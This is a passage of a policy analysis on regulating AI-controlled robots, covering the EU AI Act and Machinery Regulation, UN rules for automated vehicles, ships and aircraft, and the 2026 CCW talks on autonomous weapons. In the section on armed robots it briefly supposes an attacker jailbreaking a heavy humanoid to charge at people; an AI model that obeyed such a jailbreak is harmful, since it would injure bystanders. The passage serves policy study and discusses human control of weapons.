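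The product list, Annex I of the AI Act, has two sections. The act's full high-risk requirements apply to products in Section A. Only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, and the law for each product has to supply the other requirements. The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on:

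- risk management, training data, documentation and record-keeping
- instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management and the retention of logs
- monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents

The move does not in itself delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products, because those also take effect in August 2028. Until then, makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once the Commission has cited them. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as reorganising the obligations, not eliminating them, but warns that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

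The new requirements may not cover the most important AI model in a robot, the one that controls its movements. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment. A vision-language-action model that moves a heavy arm probably passes the first test, because the amended AI Act counts as a safety component any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. But if a conventional scanner stops the arm, the Machinery Regulation lets the maker assess the robot without a third party. The model would then not be high-risk and the new requirements would not apply to it, although the robot as a whole would still have to be safe.

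The amendments also let member states authorise trials of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before sale, provided the company first agrees a testing plan with the authority. A country that allowed such trials could learn how humanoids behave among people before it had to decide whether to allow thousands of them.

### What the AI Office can do about a robot's model

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer and to evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are unusually strong, because testing institutes in other countries mostly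 have to ask for access.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover a robot's model only if it fits the Act's definition, which requires the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That could describe a vision-language-action model well. But the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a narrower rule of thumb, under which a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that produces only motor commands doesn't meet the second condition.

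Many robot companies adapt someone else's language model. Under the guidelines, a company that does this normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most robot companies would use far less, so the AI Office could question the laboratory that made the original model but perhaps not the company that adapted it to control a robot.

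The AI Office has less power over the robot itself. The 2026 amendments put it in charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For those systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, order companies to keep data and impose daily penalties. Its authority does not cover AI systems related to the products in Annex I, which still includes machinery. National authorities therefore supervise robots, even when one company makes both the model and the machine.

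This split would matter after an accident, for example if the arm with the faulty update hit a worker in Poland. The Polish authority could order the robot off the market, while the AI Office could question the model's developer if the model counts as general-purpose. The AI Act has a procedure for national authorities to get information about such a model through the AI Office, but the few articles that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery do not include it. They also do not include the duty of a model supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the maker of a high-risk system.

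Developers of general-purpose models must still document them for companies that build on them, so a robot maker would get some information about the model. But the Commission's list of rules to copy into the Machinery Regulation omits both the procedure and the supplier's duty. Parliament and the member states should restore both. Until then, the AI Office and national machinery authorities could at least agree on contact points.

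### Who re-checks a robot after an update

The Machinery Regulation deals with later changes through the idea of a "substantial modification". Anyone who makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. The definition covers digital changes, but a change has to meet all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
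- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes necessary either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The answer therefore depends on who sends the update.

| Who changes the model | Who must check the robot |
|---|---|
| The robot's maker, as planned | The maker, under its original duties; no substantial modification |
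| The model's developer, without the maker's plan | The developer, if the change meets all the conditions |
| The factory, to give the robot a new task | The factory, if the change meets all the conditions |
| A private owner, for personal use | Nobody takes on the manufacturer's duties |

A maker remains responsible for the updates it plans. Its first risk assessment must cover the changes in behaviour it intends, and the robot must remain safe under them. If an outside body certified a safety function that learns, the maker must tell that body about changes that may affect compliance. But if the maker did the assessment itself, no outsider has to review the new version. The definition also does not state how precisely a maker must foresee a change, so it is unclear whether a plan as broad as "regular model improvements" would count.

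Whether an unplanned update from the model's developer counts as a substantial modification can depend on what the factory must do to keep workers safe, even when the danger is the same. The update that doubled the arm's speed and raised the protective distance from 1.86 to 2.89 metres clearly increases the risk. If the factory had to install a second scanner and connect it to the safety controls, the update would probably be a substantial modification. If a technician could widen the existing scanner's field from a laptop, the factory would have added no device, and the developer could argue that the definition did not apply.

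EU workplace law also requires employers to have equipment inspected after changes that could make it unsafe. Employers can do this only if someone tells them about an update, because downloading a new AI model doesn't change how the robot looks. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions installed after sale, covering five years from each installation. If the model that controls the robot's arm doesn't count as safety software, its versions may be missing from the log.

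A maker can avoid much of this trouble through design. If a separate controller limits the arm to 1 metre per second and the model's updates cannot change that limit, the faulty update cannot make the arm too fast. The old protective distance remains valid without recalculation. Keeping intruders out of the controller is then a matter for cybersecurity law. No equally simple limit exists for a humanoid, because the same software moves it and keeps it standing.

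Changing the definition of a substantial modification would take a new law, since the Commission can amend only certain annexes of the Machinery Regulation by itself. The Commission could act faster through the requirements due by August 2028, which must include monitoring after sale. It could use them to make manufacturers test each new model version on the robot before release, record the version and tell the employer. To be useful, that duty should apply to every model that can move a heavy machine, including models that don't currently count as high-risk AI. The Commission would probably need the legislators' approval to extend the duty beyond high-risk AI.

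## Approving self-driving vehicles, ships and aircraft

A UN regulation already requires carmakers in dozens of countries to assess each software update before they send it to cars on the road. In June 2026 the UN forum behind that regulation adopted rules for cars that need no driver. Other UN agencies have written rules for ships without a crew and aircraft without a pilot on board. These rules are the closest existing models for regulating robots internationally, but some are more binding than others, and they don't cover most robots.

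### How the UN vehicle forum works

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but countries from other continents also participate. It runs the 1958 Agreement, a treaty under which governments adopt common technical regulations for wheeled vehicles and accept each other's approvals. A new regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast. Governments then have six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation enters into force for those that did not object.

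The regulation works through type approval, which is official permission for a vehicle design before sale:

1. The manufacturer applies to the authority of one country that applies the regulation, with documents and a sample vehicle.
2. A test laboratory designated by that authority examines both.
3. The authority checks that the factory can keep building vehicles that match the sample.
4. The authority grants the approval, and the manufacturer marks its vehicles with an E and the number of the approving country.
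5. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval without testing the design again.

The last step saves manufacturers from repeating tests in every market and lets small countries benefit from tests they could not carry out themselves. The EU relies heavily on this system. EU law uses UN regulations either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to the EU's own rules, and they once replaced more than 50 EU directives (European Commission, 2025).

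The United States, China and Canada never joined the 1958 Agreement. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government can test them after sale and order a recall. China approves cars under its national standards. All three belong instead to a 1998 agreement that produces "global technical regulations". A government that votes for one must put it through its domestic rule-making process but may decide not to adopt it, and need not recognise foreign approvals. Australia joined the 1958 Agreement but does not issue type approvals, as its representative pointed out in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

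### Regulation 157: automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves within a motorway lane. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car asks. The regulation originally set these limits:

- The car may use the system at up to 60 kilometres per hour. An amendment raised this to 130 from January 2023.
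- The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.
- If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop.
- At 60 kilometres per hour, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front.

The regulation also defines which collisions the car must be able to avoid. If a slower vehicle cuts into the lane in plain view, the car must avoid hitting it whenever the time left before a collision is more than:

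v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is the assumed braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes work fully. If the automated car travels at 60 kilometres per hour and the other vehicle at 30, the difference is 8.33 metres per second and the threshold is 1.04 seconds. The car must therefore avoid a collision if the other vehicle enters its lane more than about 8.7 metres ahead.

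Laboratories in Germany and Japan, for example, can both run this test and should get the same result, which makes it fairly easy for one country to trust another's approval. But this depends on the small range of situations that can arise on a motorway. Nobody has drawn up a comparable list of situations for a robot in a kitchen.

### Regulation 156: software updates

UN Regulation 156 took effect at the same time and covers updates to all kinds of vehicle software. A carmaker must have a system for managing updates, and an approval authority certifies that system for up to three years. Before each release, the carmaker must check whether the update affects anything an existing approval depends on. If it does, the carmaker must get the approval extended or apply for a new one. The carmaker must also record which vehicles an update is for. If an update fails, the vehicle must restore the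 old software or put itself in a safe state.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is less strict than Regulation 156 about changes the maker has planned. If robots came under a rule like Regulation 156, a maker that wanted to release an update doubling an arm's speed would have to recognize that the approval assumed the lower speed and return to the authority first. It could not leave the question to the laboratory that supplied the model, because the company that holds the approval is responsible for the whole machine.

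The weakness is that the maker decides first whether an update matters, and the authority audits the maker's procedures without examining every release. An engineer can usually tell whether a new map display affects the brakes, but may not know how retraining a neural network has changed a robot's behaviour.

Regulation 156 also gives approved software an identification number that an inspector can read from the vehicle. The number has to change only when an update requires a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same number may run different software. A similar regulation for robots should require a new number for every version of the AI model. An authority could then find every robot with a faulty update without relying on the maker's judgement of which changes were important.

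### Regulation 185: cars without a driver

WP.29 adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, numbered 185 in documents compiled by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers systems that do all the driving in cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle. A parallel global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement serves countries such as the United States and China.

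Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force at the start of December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but this conflicts with the six months that the 1958 Agreement gives governments to object. Regulation 157 took seven months to take effect, from June 2020 to January 2021. On the same timetable, Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027.

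The regulation puts four main duties on the manufacturer:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and reducing risks over the whole life of the driving system, and submit it to an audit.
- It must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It must monitor how vehicles perform after sale and report on it.
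- It must fit a recorder that stores safety data for the authorities.

A safety case consists of claims and the evidence for each. A manufacturer might claim that its car can cope with a child running out from between parked cars. It could support this with thousands of simulated variations, track tests with a dummy and records from road trials. The simulations count only if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. The car must also obey traffic rules and drive at least as safely as a competent human.

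Testing alone could hardly prove that an automated vehicle is as safe as human drivers. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated system is no worse, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death. A thousand test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take five years to cover that distance, which is why reporting after sale matters so much.

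Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the two drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes mutual recognition riskier. Two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, yet the stricter country would have to accept the other's approval. A manufacturer might then apply to the most lenient authority.

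According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), experts planned to bring a guide to a September 2026 meeting so that authorities would interpret the rules in the same way. Switzerland had asked whether a clause on the competences of approval authorities applied to countries that only receive approved vehicles. Britain's representative replied that it applied only to countries that grant approvals. A country with few specialists can therefore take part, but it relies on the judgement of authorities abroad.

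The major powers are also keeping their own rules. In January, China's representative described a national regulation based on the global draft, with more detailed provisions added. The American representative said that her government would publish the draft for public comment. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

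WP.29 also had to amend about 90 older regulations, partly so they could apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Robot laws will need similar amendments wherever they were written for machines with a human operator.

### Ships that can sail without a crew

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. Autonomous ships must still comply with the binding treaty on safety at sea, known as SOLAS.

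IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships that fall under the first chapter of SOLAS and have systems that allow autonomous or remote operation. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, though IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships where practicable. The code excludes warships and other state vessels on non-commercial service. It applies to individual autonomous functions even if a crew on board handles everything else.

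Approval starts with a document that describes how the ship will operate. The government of the country where the ship is registered, or an organisation it recognises, approves a preliminary design, reviews tests and simulations, and then issues a safety certificate. Any control centre on land needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

The operating document must define the ship's "operational envelope", meaning what the ship can do and under what conditions. A small container ship might be allowed to sail between two ports in waves of up to two metres, as long as its satellite link works. If one camera fails but the ship can still meet those conditions, it is in a "degraded state" and may continue. If it can no longer meet them, it must enter a planned "fallback state", which might mean dropping anchor.

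Under the code, the operator must re-evaluate the same document after any change to hardware, software, operation or management. Updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of software can lead to an extra survey. Adding a second ship to a control centre approved for one may require the government to review its original assumptions. That would be a good rule for companies that want one person to supervise a growing number of robots.

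IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no* (2026) says that the ship's master remains responsible at all times, even when on land. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of its voluntary code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations found this timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036. Governments are supposed to collect experience with the voluntary code first, but the working group ran out of time to plan how, and the committee put that planning on the agenda for December 2026.

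### Aircraft with the pilot on the ground

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, assumes that somebody is flying the aircraft. Its rules for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft require a licence for the remote pilot, a certificate of airworthiness for the aircraft, and a certificate for the operator. The ICAO Council adopted the operator rules in 2024. They apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*.

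The standards have more legal force than the ship code. A state has to follow them unless it notifies ICAO that its own rules differ. Australia publishes its differences in Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026), which already lists the new part on remotely piloted aircraft. But ICAO depends on states to enforce the standards they accept. CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ICAO called states' enforcement of the rules of the air "inconsistent".

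ICAO's rules for remotely piloted aircraft would not cover an aircraft that chose its own route with no pilot able to intervene. The rules concern controlled airspace and controlled aerodromes, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*, so they have little to do with a small drone that delivers a parcel across town. ICAO was still working on how remotely piloted aircraft should detect and avoid other aircraft, and on procedures for the radio link to the pilot. Its Legal Committee wants more work on how the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation, applies when nobody on board is flying the aircraft. ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026) reports that the aim is to avoid fragmented national rules.

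### Delivery robots and machines with legs

The 1958 and 1998 agreements cover only wheeled vehicles and their parts. A four-legged robot that carries parcels along the same street as a driverless van falls outside both, even if their software is very similar. Even with wheels on its feet, the robot would not necessarily come under Regulation 185, which covers only certain categories of motor vehicle.

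Small delivery robots are harder to classify. The UN defines a goods vehicle as a power-driven vehicle with at least four wheels that carries goods, and a six-wheeled pavement robot almost fits that definition. But EU vehicle law covers such vehicles only if they can exceed 25 kilometres per hour, and the EU's separate law on light vehicles excludes those without a seat. A slow robot with no seat therefore probably counts as machinery under EU law.

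| Delivery machine | Law that would probably apply to it in the EU |
|---|---|
| Driverless van at 50 kilometres per hour | Vehicle law, including Regulation 185 once it applies |
| Six-wheeled pavement robot at 6 kilometres per hour | Machinery Regulation |
| Four-legged robot that takes a parcel to the door | Machinery Regulation |
| Small drone that lowers a parcel into a garden | EU and national aviation law |

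The Machinery Regulation protects people by requiring autonomous mobile machinery either to work in an enclosed zone or to detect people and obstacles nearby. A pavement robot would have to detect them. But its maker does not have to meet Regulation 185's requirements for a data recorder and performance reports. If a company used the same driving software in a van and a pavement robot, the vehicle authority might learn about a fault that the machinery authority did not. National or local traffic law would still decide whether the robot may use the pavement.

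WP.29's experts concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles may need a future vehicle category, depending on what governments and industry want (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Demand may be slow to appear, since the motorcycle industry's association told WP.29 in March that its members made no automated light four-wheelers and that it saw no urgent need to amend the older rules for them. A new category for delivery robots would be worthwhile if it extended the reporting duties to them, but not if it subjected a 30-kilogram machine to crash tests designed for vans.

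### What could work for general-purpose robots

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing policies for autonomous vehicles and industrial robots do not cover the full range of concerns about embodied AI, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification. The clauses that state what these policies apply to support the claim about coverage, but several of the policies' methods would work for robots with little change.

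Control of software updates is the best candidate for extending from vehicles to other robots, because it does not depend on where a machine operates. Audited safety management and reporting after sale don't depend on location either. A data recorder would help investigators as much in a warehouse as on a road, but in a home it would need strict limits on who could see the recordings.

Robot regulators should copy another aviation practice. When an aircraft crashes abroad, ICAO's standards entitle the countries that designed and built it to send representatives to the investigation. After a robot accident in a Polish warehouse, a similar rule could bring in the countries where companies trained the robot's model and built its body. The rule would give Polish investigators a regular channel to those countries' authorities, which they now lack, but it would also need to require those countries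 to obtain the developer's records.

Regulators could also apply the operational envelope to general-purpose robots, though each robot would then be general-purpose only within its approved setting. For example, a regulator could approve a humanoid to move boxes of up to 15 kilograms on level floors among trained workers. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore similarly propose certifying robots for a particular setting. Enforcing the limit is harder than at sea, where each autonomous system is expected under the ship code to detect whether it is still within its design conditions. Instruments can measure wind, but a robot would have to recognise that a visitor is a child or that an unlabelled bottle contains acid. Until robots can do this reliably, people will have to control who and what enters the area.

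Planned fallback states make sense for robots too, but they are harder to engineer for a humanoid, which can't just brake to a halt as a car does.

The comparison with a competent human is much less useful outside traffic. Drivers take a test and follow a written code, and there are decades of statistics on their accidents. There is no equivalent standard for tidying a bedroom while a toddler plays on the floor. A regulator would have to choose a separate benchmark for each kind of task, and for many tasks it would have to collect the injury data first. There is also no indoor equivalent of controlled airspace, because no controller keeps people and robots apart in a hospital corridor.

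Governments should probably leave mutual recognition of robot approvals until last. It works for Regulation 157 because authorities can repeat the same tests, but it is not yet clear whether it can work for safety cases under Regulation 185. If governments promised to accept each other's approvals before agreeing how to judge a robot, the weakest authority could set the standard for all of them. They could start by exchanging safety cases and accident reports, and recognise approvals only for settings where their authorities had independently reached the same conclusions.

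## Limiting autonomous weapons

The EU's Machinery Regulation, the ship code and the draft ISO standard for walking robots all exclude weapons or military machines. Governments use a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. After more than a decade of talks, they have not agreed on any specific rules for such weapons. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text, which may not be binding.

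### The Convention and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The limits on particular weapons are in five protocols:

- Protocol I (1980): weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect
- Protocol II (1980, revised 1996): mines, booby traps and similar devices
- Protocol III (1980): incendiary weapons
- Protocol IV (1995): lasers designed to blind
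- Protocol V (2003): unexploded munitions left after fighting

A state joins the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by accepting at least two of its protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A new protocol needs 20 acceptances to enter into force. Russia could therefore stay out of a protocol on autonomous weapons while other states applied it among themselves. But the Convention's 128 parties adopt texts by consensus, so Russia can also block the protocol's adoption.

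Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, says that the parties have adopted no new law on weapons in 30 years. This claim overlooks Protocol V, though that protocol mainly concerns clearing up after a war.

One country can also hold up proceedings. Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for an annual meeting unless observers faced restrictions, so the parties met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

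### Defining the weapon by what it does

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human action. It need not look like a robot. Conn (2025) points out that militaries usually classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose, and that autonomy can be built into weapons in any of these categories. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon even if it uses no modern AI, while a drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not.

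In 2013, the CCW parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held three informal expert meetings before forming a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. A system still counts if a person described the target beforehand, or if it only injures people or damages objects.

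In September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the final definition depends on what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Protocol IV does use purpose, and covers only lasers specifically designed to blind. Capability is the better test for general-purpose robots, since a maker can truthfully say that they were designed for no particular purpose. But under this test, a software update could turn a remote-controlled gun into an autonomous weapon.

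In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that military personnel have chosen. If an officer picks out three tanks and sends a robot to destroy them, the exception seems to apply. If the officer tells the robot to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the definition covers the robot because it selects the targets.

Sari (2026) notes that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons defines an operator as a person. Putting one AI system in charge of another would therefore not solve the problem of human control, at least under American policy.

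### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements in an automatic transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

- a definition of lethal autonomous weapons
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions
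- human judgement and control sufficient to comply with the law
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life
- human responsibility and accountability

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions in attack.

The December draft shows what human control could mean in practice. Commanders would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. People would have to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and the weapon would not be allowed to significantly change its own mission through machine learning. For a robot with a vision-language-action model, these requirements would at least mean blocking new instructions from anyone outside the chain of command.

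Russia, the United States and some other countries weakened the text of the agreed elements before its adoption, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The last four matter most for robots that run on neural networks, because nobody can predict such a robot's next move by reading its code, though an army can still test its reliability.

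The elements don't create legal duties. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads even the paragraphs that use "must" as restating obligations each state already has.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, but Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

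The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Its previous mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group may now write the instrument itself, which is modest progress for three years' work.

Conference president Julien Thöni said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the finished text could be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from carrying out its intended main task of reviewing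 how states apply the existing Convention.

Three different counts of supporters are in circulation.

| Where | How many states | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations on a binding instrument |
| UN General Assembly's First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | A resolution that called for negotiating an instrument |
| Review Conference, November 2026 | About 100 | Binding rules |

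The figure of 163 comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as quoted by Anews. The First Committee deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members, many of which don't belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It votes by majority and its resolutions aren't binding, so a government commits itself to little by supporting one. The figure for Geneva is an estimate. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that cites Reuters, gives "around 100", while the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95.

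Support was already high before the October vote. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. A separate series of resolutions covers military AI in general, including systems that do not select targets. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 167 votes for the 2025 text on military AI and five against, including those of the United States, Russia and Israel.

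The same three countries opposed the push for binding rules in Geneva, according to Khaama Press. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's report accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The report contradicts itself about Europe: it lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of new binding law, but also describes European and NATO states as supportive of a new protocol or open to one. China was apparently open to a protocol too. At the September preparatory meeting it had asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

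### Whether existing law is enough

At that meeting, Russia said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

This argument has some merit. The basic rules of humanitarian law concern what happens to civilians, whatever weapon an army uses, so they still apply when the technology changes. If a machine could recognise a tank more reliably than a frightened soldier, banning it might lead to more civilian deaths.

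Each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret. Two armies could examine the same robot and disagree about how much human control the law requires, and neither would have to explain its conclusion to the other. For this reason, Austria warned the preparatory meeting about a "myriad of national approaches".

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes rules that go beyond existing law. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule would rule out targeting a civilian bus, even though an army may lawfully attack one while it carries soldiers, because a weapon programmed to recognise the bus could strike an hour later, when it is carrying civilians again.

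Opponents can answer that attacking the second group of passengers is already illegal, and that a complete ban on targeting people would also forbid lawful attacks on soldiers far from any civilians. The ICRC responds that soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law protects them too. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

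Verifying compliance is a harder problem for the ICRC's proposed ban. A four-legged robot with a rifle looks the same whether a soldier or the robot's software fires it, so other countries would struggle to tell from outside whether its owner respected the ban. Existing law has the same weakness, which is a reason to require a record of who authorised each shot rather than to reject the ban.

On balance, the argument for a ban on targeting people is stronger, especially for robots that walk. A machine that climbs stairs is most useful inside buildings, where fighters and civilians are hardest to tell apart.

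### Which armed robots a new instrument would cover

The table applies the definition to six cases, on the assumption that states keep the Convention's present scope.

| Robot | Does it fit the definition? | Would a CCW instrument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An army's four-legged robot whose rifle a soldier aims and fires remotely | No, if its software cannot select and attack targets | No, though humanitarian law still applies |
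| The same robot with software that selects people and shoots | Yes | Yes |
| A delivery robot that rebels in a civil war have fitted with a bomb and target-recognition software | Yes | Yes, in states that accept the rules for civil wars |
| A police robot whose weapon an officer fires remotely | No, with the same condition | No |
| A police robot that selects and shoots a suspect | Yes | No, outside armed conflict |
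| An unarmed warehouse robot | No | No |

Converted civilian robots are covered if they select their own targets in a war, because the draft definition refers to a combination of weapons and other components and doesn't require the same company to have made both. It is less clear whether a robot is covered if it does the damage itself, with no weapon attached. For example, an attacker could jailbreak a heavy humanoid and make it charge at people. The expert group could settle this by stating that a machine counts as a weapon when someone uses it as one.

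National law would still deal with criminals who use autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons, Anews reports. A prohibition would help mainly by making these weapons scarcer, since a gang that turns a shop-bought robot into a weapon is already breaking the law.

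### Police robots

In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman by detonating explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision a week later after public protest. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, because people controlled the Dallas robot and would have controlled those in San Francisco.

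The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would not cover a police robot used outside armed conflict, even one that chose its own target. A 2001 amendment extended the CCW to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and other violence below the level of armed conflict. Human rights law applies to policing and permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks autonomous weapons used against people would probably be incompatible with those rules. But in September the experts drafting the new instrument narrowed their text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which makes the instrument less likely to address policing.

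The other rules leave much the same gap for police robots. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for police purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which would cover police robots in full, is almost certainly not in force. The quickest remedy is national legislation requiring an officer to decide on each use of force. An international rule would require either extending the CCW's scope or negotiating a treaty elsewhere, such as in the General Assembly.

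### Manufacture and the makers' pledge

The expert group's December draft would have had states refrain from manufacturing autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That clause would have affected few robot factories, because an ordinary four-legged robot has many lawful uses and becomes a weapon only after someone arms it. By September the references to design and development were gone. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the report does not restrict legitimate industrial activity or require anyone to share source code or training data. For now, a government that wants to keep robots from foreign armies must rely mostly on export controls.

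In October 2022 the robot makers Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look for technical features that reduce the risk of weaponisation. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

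No outside body monitors the pledge, there is no penalty for breaking it, and companies that did not sign it have continued to work on armed robots. In 2024, the US Army tested a rifle mounted on a four-legged robot in Saudi Arabia. The robot came from Ghost Robotics, a non-signatory. The same year, an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for less than $10,000.

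Others may also arm a signatory's machines without its help. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. The robot closely resembled a model made by Unitree, a signatory that has denied selling to the Chinese army. It could still have been Unitree's, since an army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer.

Boston Dynamics has supported turning part of the pledge into law. A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023 would have banned making, selling or operating robots fitted with weapons, with exceptions for the armed forces and their contractors. Such a law would apply to workshops that attach guns to robots, which neither the pledge nor the Geneva talks cover. Governments could also require robot makers to stop sending updates to any machine they learn has been armed, although a robot that works offline would keep running.

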